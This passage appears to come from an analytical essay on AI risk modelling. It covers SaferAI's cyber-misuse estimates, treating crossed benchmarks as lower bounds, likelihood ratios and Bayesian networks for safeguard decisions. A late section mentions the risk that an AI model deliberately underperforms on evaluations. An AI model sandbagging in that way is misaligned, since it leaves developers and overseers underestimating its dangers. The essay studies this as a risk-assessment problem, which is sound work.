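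To estimate how much AI would help, the researchers picked five challenges from Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team took. For each challenge, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve that challenge but none harder. From the answers, they estimated the group's chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and 40% to 65% with one that saturated Cybench.

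The panel was very small. SaferAI invited 20 experts, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those because they misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two separate groups. The table averages the final answers of the five people whose published estimates cover all the challenges.

| Fastest human time on the hardest challenge the AI model can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
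|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest challenge, the five answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. None is between 40% and 65%, so the published range is a compromise between two groups and doesn't represent anyone's own opinion.

The groups disagreed about what Cybench measures. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve Cybench's hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought capture-the-flag challenges were too tidy, because real malware development involves many connected problems. Group B also thought few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI model. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to ask whether a challenge resembled a real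 network as well as whether it was hard.

Another Cybench score could not settle this disagreement, because both groups had already assumed the same score. Murray and colleagues conclude that "building more CTFs won't help" and recommend measuring the step more directly, for example with uplift studies. They also acknowledge that the experts had only 15 minutes per challenge, and that some felt pushed towards higher answers because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

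The disagreement greatly affects the final estimate. If nothing else in the scenario changes, expected damage is proportional to the chance of success at this step. An AI model that can solve the hardest challenge therefore multiplies expected damage by 1.5 according to Group B and by 2.9 according to Group A.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a fuller method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It defines the hardest task an AI model can solve more strictly. The model has to solve that task more than nine times in ten, solve the easier tasks too, and mostly fail at anything harder. For each scenario, the method multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimate each of these four factors at about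 five levels of AI ability, giving a range as well as a best guess, and a computer combines the ranges by drawing many random samples.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. The last column compares the estimated risk with autumn 2025 AI to the risk without AI.

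| Attackers | Attack | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Tricking a business into paying a false invoice | Higher |
| Very small crime groups | Stealing data with bought passwords | Higher |
| Very small crime groups | Stealing passwords through phishing and selling them | Higher |
| Crime syndicates | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
| Crime syndicates | Ransomware against a small or medium company | Higher |
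| Crime syndicates | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| State-level hackers | Cutting off power from a regional electricity company | Higher |
| State-level hackers | Cutting off power from a major electricity company | Higher |
| A leading state's top cyber unit | Stealing weapons designs | Lower |

The estimates were significantly higher again for AI that saturated both benchmarks.

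The two decreases are probably not real. Human experts estimated only the scenario of a ransomware attack on a smaller company. The estimates for the other eight came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. These simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages even where they predicted little change.

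In the one scenario that both kinds of expert estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The uncertainty in that scenario is also wide. Without AI, the researchers assume 10 crime groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, or $102 million a year in total. With the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely total is $103 million for the AI of autumn 2025, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. At saturation it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. These most likely totals are the peaks of lopsided distributions, so they can't be compared directly with the baseline, which is a simple product. Going from the AI of autumn 2025 to saturation roughly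 doubles the most likely total, while the 90% range at either level spans a factor of about 100 or more.

### What the figure for saturation describes

SaferAI's method allows only unsaturated benchmarks, which should prevent trouble with crossed tests. Cybench qualified in autumn 2025, when the best score the researchers used was 55%, but no longer did by April 2026.

The experts estimated the risk at saturation for an AI model that can do the hardest task they considered and mostly fails at harder ones. On BountyBench, that task is the hardest of the 47 that SaferAI ranked, so nobody can use the benchmark to check whether the AI model fails at anything harder. On Cybench, it ranks 38th of 42, so testers can check the four harder tasks. But an AI model that solves those too is stronger than the one the experts had in mind, and Cybench can't show by how much.

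An AI model that can barely solve every task gets the same estimate as one that solves them all easily, so the saturation figure describes only the weakest AI model that could have produced the result.

Even below saturation, real AI models don't neatly solve every task up to one difficulty level and fail the rest. The researchers' best BountyBench result came from an AI agent that solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To assign it a single level, they added up these ranks, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This method is crude, but the agent's many failures at least put some upper limit on its ability, whereas after saturation there are no failures to set one.

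How much this matters depends on which parts of the risk model use the benchmark. In the smaller-company ransomware scenario, five of the ten estimated factors depend on Cybench and five on BountyBench. The simulated experts thought that progress from the AI of autumn 2025 to one that saturates Cybench would make little difference to the attack itself. Their most likely estimate for the chance of spreading through the victim's network rises only from 70% to 71%, because they expected the network's layout to matter more than the attacker's skill. With the same progress on BountyBench, their most likely estimate for the number of crime groups rises from 12 to 18, and for the chance of getting into the network from 66% to 77%.

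In this scenario, an AI model far beyond BountyBench is a bigger concern than one far beyond Cybench, because all five BountyBench factors multiply one another. If each factor is 20% higher than its saturation figure, the expected damage is about 2.5 times as high (1.2⁵).

### Enter a crossing as a lower bound

A crossed test shows that an AI model's ability is above some level, so a risk modeller should enter the result as a minimum. Similarly, when patients are still alive at the end of a five-year trial, medical statisticians record their survival time as at least five years, because recording exactly five would make the treatment look worse than it is.

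In SaferAI's pilot, the five answers for the hardest challenge average 58%. Suppose a modeller adds two levels beyond the benchmark and gives them made-up chances of success, 70% for an AI model somewhat past it and 85% for one far past it. The estimate then depends on how likely each level is.

| Just past the benchmark (58%) | Somewhat past (70%) | Far past (85%) | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
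| 100% | 0% | 0% | 58% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 67% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 75% |

Using the experts' top figure means choosing the first row, which assumes that the AI model is no stronger than a perfect score requires. All three rows are consistent with a perfect score, so the modeller has to choose among them using harder tests or evidence about how quickly AI models have been improving.

The 58% estimate of the chance of success can be too low by a factor of at most 1.7, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The number of attackers and the number of attacks have no such limit. In SaferAI's cyber study, the human experts disagreed much more about those quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark task got harder. A modeller who has time to extend only a few estimates beyond the benchmark should start with the numbers of attackers and attacks.

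Passing a test shows that an AI model has at least a certain level of ability, but this sets a minimum for harm only if harm increases with ability. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose with each harder task. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, perhaps because their estimates depended more on the task's relevance than on what else the AI model could presumably do. A modeller should check for such drops before using any of these figures as a minimum.

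When an AI model has crossed a rule-out line, the risk model should set the AI model's minimum capability at that line, not at the capability threshold above it. If the test isn't saturated, the modeller should also use the score.

### Use the likelihood ratio for the current generation

Some risk models store a likelihood ratio for each test and use it to update the estimated chance that an AI model is dangerous. That ratio goes out of date as more harmless AI models cross the line. In the worked example, the ratio for a high score fell from 2.45 when 40% of harmless models crossed the line to 1.03 when 95% did.

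A modeller who keeps using the old ratio would overestimate the number of dangerous AI models in the later generation. Of 1,000 models in that generation, 956 cross the line, and 196 of those are dangerous. With a starting estimate of 20%, the old ratio gives each model that crosses the line a 38% chance of being dangerous, which predicts 363 dangerous models. The current ratio gives 20.5%, which predicts the correct 196.

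Suppose a developer updates the ratio by running the test on 20 recent AI models that it is confident are harmless, and 19 cross. The best estimate is that 95% of harmless models cross, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 99.9%. Even at the bottom of that interval, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and a crossing raises the estimate from 20% to 25%. Twenty models are therefore enough to show that a crossing is weak evidence, but not to measure exactly how weak.

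This method tends to overstate the evidence. The models that a developer can confidently call harmless are often older or smaller, so they cross the threshold less often than harmless models of the newest generation would, which makes the estimated ratio too high.

### Withdraw the old low probability

Suppose last year's AI model scored low on a rule-out test, so its developer estimated a 0.8% chance that it was dangerous. This year's model scores above the test's threshold. It would be a mistake to treat that score as proof of danger, or to keep the estimate at 0.8% just because the score isn't proof.

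A less obvious version of the second mistake is to start from 0.8% and update it with the right likelihood ratio. The 0.8% depended on a low score that the new model didn't get. The developer should instead apply the ratio to the estimate it would have made without the test, which was 20% in the worked example.

| What the developer does after a crossing | Estimate if 40% of harmless models cross | Estimate if 95% cross |
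|---|---|---|
| Treats it as proof of danger | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps the old estimate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Updates the old estimate | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Returns to 20% and updates that | 38% | 20.5% |

If 40% of harmless models cross the test, 516 of the 1,000 models in the worked example cross it, and 196 of those are dangerous. Treating a crossing as proof of danger predicts 516 dangerous models, keeping the old estimate predicts about 4, and updating the old estimate predicts about 10. Only the last row of the table gives the correct number, 196.

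The same reasoning applies if a developer retests an old AI model with better tools and it now crosses the threshold. But if last year's model had already crossed it, the developer should start from its current estimate for that model.

After a crossing, the final estimate depends mostly on the starting estimate. With a ratio of 2.45, a developer that starts at 5% ends at 11%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 71%. The developer therefore needs to explain where its starting estimate comes from.

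Besides benchmarks, Murray and colleagues list expert red-teaming, uplift studies and reports of real incidents as sources of evidence. They built their method on benchmarks because red-teaming and uplift studies are expensive and quickly go out of date, while incident reports are still scarce. Those are good reasons as long as the benchmark is informative. Once a model has passed it, red-teaming and uplift studies are often the only evidence that can change the risk estimate much.

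Some studies directly measure a quantity in the risk model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated phishing emails. Emails written by human experts did about as well, while 12% of people clicked on links in ordinary phishing emails. A modeller can use a click rate without guessing what a benchmark score implies about criminals.

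Real crime figures can also be used to correct a risk model. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI saturates BountyBench, attacks per crime group will rise substantially, enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. If AI saturates the benchmark and the rise doesn't appear, SaferAI should lower its estimates. The evidence would still be hard to interpret, because defences and AI models both change while the firms collect data.

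### Do not multiply tests that repeat one another

An AI model often crosses the lines on several tests in the same area. Suppose a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous crosses the lines on three biology exams, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.45. If the exams are independent, the combined ratio is 2.45³, or 14.7, and the chance rises to 79%. If they all measure the same knowledge, the second and third crossings add nothing, and the chance rises only to 38%.

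In the second case, the same 516 models cross all three lines, and 196 of them are dangerous. A developer that multiplied the ratios would expect 406 to be dangerous.

Most tests are somewhere in between. To find the right ratio for the second exam, the developer needs to know how often harmless models cross it *given that they have crossed the first*. Suppose that 80% of them do, and that 90% of harmless models that cross the first two also cross the third. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 99% chance of crossing each of the later exams after crossing the earlier ones. The combined ratio is then

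2.45 × (0.99 ÷ 0.80) × (0.99 ÷ 0.90) = 3.3

and the chance of danger is 45%. The developer can estimate the 80% and 90% from the same reference models that it uses to keep the ratio for each test up to date.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several low scores can cause an even larger error. Three independent low scores, each with a ratio of 1/30, would reduce a 20% chance of danger to about 1 in 108,000. But if the AI model scored low on all three because the testers used the same poor scaffold, the second and third results would add no evidence to the first, and the chance would still be about 1 in 120.

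An uncrossed test can outweigh several crossed ones. For an AI model that crosses two of the lines and scores low on the third test, the chance of danger is 4.8% if the tests are independent, and lower if the two crossings provide overlapping evidence. So it made sense for Anthropic to pay attention to the few biology lines that its models hadn't crossed. But a mistake about the last uncrossed test, such as relying on a task that an attacker could skip, would have serious consequences.

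### Do Bayesian networks help?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show how each one affects the probabilities of others. When someone enters new evidence about one quantity, a computer updates the rest. SaferAI uses such networks to combine its estimates. Jackson and colleagues recommend them for setting limits on cyber risk, and object that developers' current thresholds mostly treat an AI model as risky above a line and safe below it, with no probabilities in between.

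A network can account for overlap between tests by including whatever they have in common. Suppose three exams all depend on general knowledge of biology, which 98% of dangerous AI models and 40% of harmless ones have. A model with this knowledge has a 95% chance of crossing each exam's threshold, and a model without it has a 10% chance.

| Exams crossed | Chance of danger from the network | Chance of danger from multiplying the ratios |
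|---|---|---|
| None taken | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 38% | 53% |
| 3 | 38% | 70% |

The network's estimate never goes above 38%, however many exams of this kind the developer adds. The exams can only show that the AI model has biology knowledge, which 40% of harmless models also have.

SaferAI's networks account for some of the connections between their estimates. Several steps of an attack depend on the same benchmark score, and each random sample takes all its figures from a single expert, so an optimist's view of one step isn't combined with a pessimist's view of another. But the networks leave out other connections, such as that more criminals might attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed.

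They also assume that the evaluations are accurate. Murray and colleagues warn that poor elicitation, or an AI model that underperforms on purpose, could make the estimates from every risk model that uses the scores too low at once. They expect that the probability of this, if included, would matter more than any other number. That seems right for low scores, as the example with the poor scaffold suggests. The problem matters less for a test that has been crossed, because better elicitation would only have raised the score.

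SaferAI's networks could also represent a lower bound with a small change. A user can already spread probability over several levels of AI ability, but the highest level corresponds to the hardest benchmark task. The modeller would have to add higher levels and ask experts about AI models whose ability no benchmark task describes. The pilot's experts disagreed widely even with a task to look at, so they would probably disagree more without one.

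Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree about the threats, and there is no record of disasters to check a network's predictions against. They also note that someone has to review a network's structure and its numbers regularly. A good time to review the structure is after an AI model crosses a test, because a test that used to affect the final estimate strongly may now hardly affect it.

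They also suggest a sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. For a crossed test, the modeller could vary how far past the threshold the AI is assumed to be. A harder version of the test should be a priority if the estimated damage changes a lot, but would be of little use if it hardly changes, as would probably happen with Cybench in the ransomware scenario.

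Bayesian networks can stop a developer from counting the same evidence three times, and they make the developer's assumptions easier to criticise. But they can't replace the information that a crossed test no longer provides.

### When does the estimate change a decision?

A developer doesn't need a precise estimate of the chance that an AI model is dangerous if every plausible estimate leads to the same choice. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth buying if the chance of danger is above 5%, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million.

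At 0.8%, the expected harm is less than $2 million, so the developer shouldn't buy the safeguards. At 38%, it is $76 million, so the developer should. The first crossing therefore changes the decision. The developer should also buy them at 20%, where the expected harm is $40 million, so the decision is the same whether the crossing is real evidence of danger or merely removes the old reassurance.

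A developer that treats the crossed test as proof of danger buys the same safeguards it should buy at 38%. Keeping the old estimate of 0.8%, or raising it only to 2%, is a more serious error because it leaves a possibly dangerous AI model unprotected. If the only way to prevent the harm cost $100 million, the break-even probability would be 50%, and overestimating the risk would matter more. The developer would then be wrong to pay at 38%, but might do so if it had multiplied the evidence from three overlapping tests and arrived at 79%.

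The same figures show what running the test is worth. Without a test, a developer that starts at 20% buys the safeguards for every AI model. The test saves money when a low score makes the safeguards unnecessary, but the developer must then accept the harm from the few dangerous models that score low.

| Harmless models that cross | Chance of danger after a low score | Average value of the test per AI model |
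|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8% | $4.0 million |
| 60% | 1.2% | $2.4 million |
| 80% | 2.4% | $0.8 million |
| 95% | 9.1% | Nothing |

In the last row, even a low score leaves the chance of danger above 5%. The developer should buy the safeguards whatever the result, so running the test would not change this decision.

Real safeguards prevent only some of the harm. If they prevented a quarter of it, the break-even point would rise from 5% to 20%, and the difference between 20% and 38% would begin to matter. SaferAI's cyber models can't yet inform this part of the decision, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

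The $200 million figure is also uncertain. SaferAI's method uses experts' estimates of average damage, and Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. A developer worried about such events should buy safeguards at a lower probability than the average damage suggests.

Some decisions depend on how far an AI model is past the capability threshold. Suppose a model far past it could do another $2 billion of harm that ordinary safeguards wouldn't stop, and the developer could prevent this only by not releasing the model, which would mean giving up $500 million in revenue. The developer should withhold the model if the chance that it is that strong is above 25%.

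The earlier bell-curve example gives the chances for AI models that have all crossed the same line but come from generations with different average ability. On the ability scale, the line is at 0, the threshold is at 1, and "far beyond" means above 2.

| Average ability of the generation | Past the threshold | Buy the $10 million safeguards? | Far beyond the threshold | Give up $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
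| 0 | 32% | Yes | 4.6% | No |
| 1.5 | 74% | Yes | 33% | Yes |
| 3 | 98% | Yes | 84% | Yes |

A crossed test is enough to justify the cheaper safeguards in all three generations. Whether to withhold the AI model depends on its generation, which the developer has to determine from harder tests or other evidence about the model.
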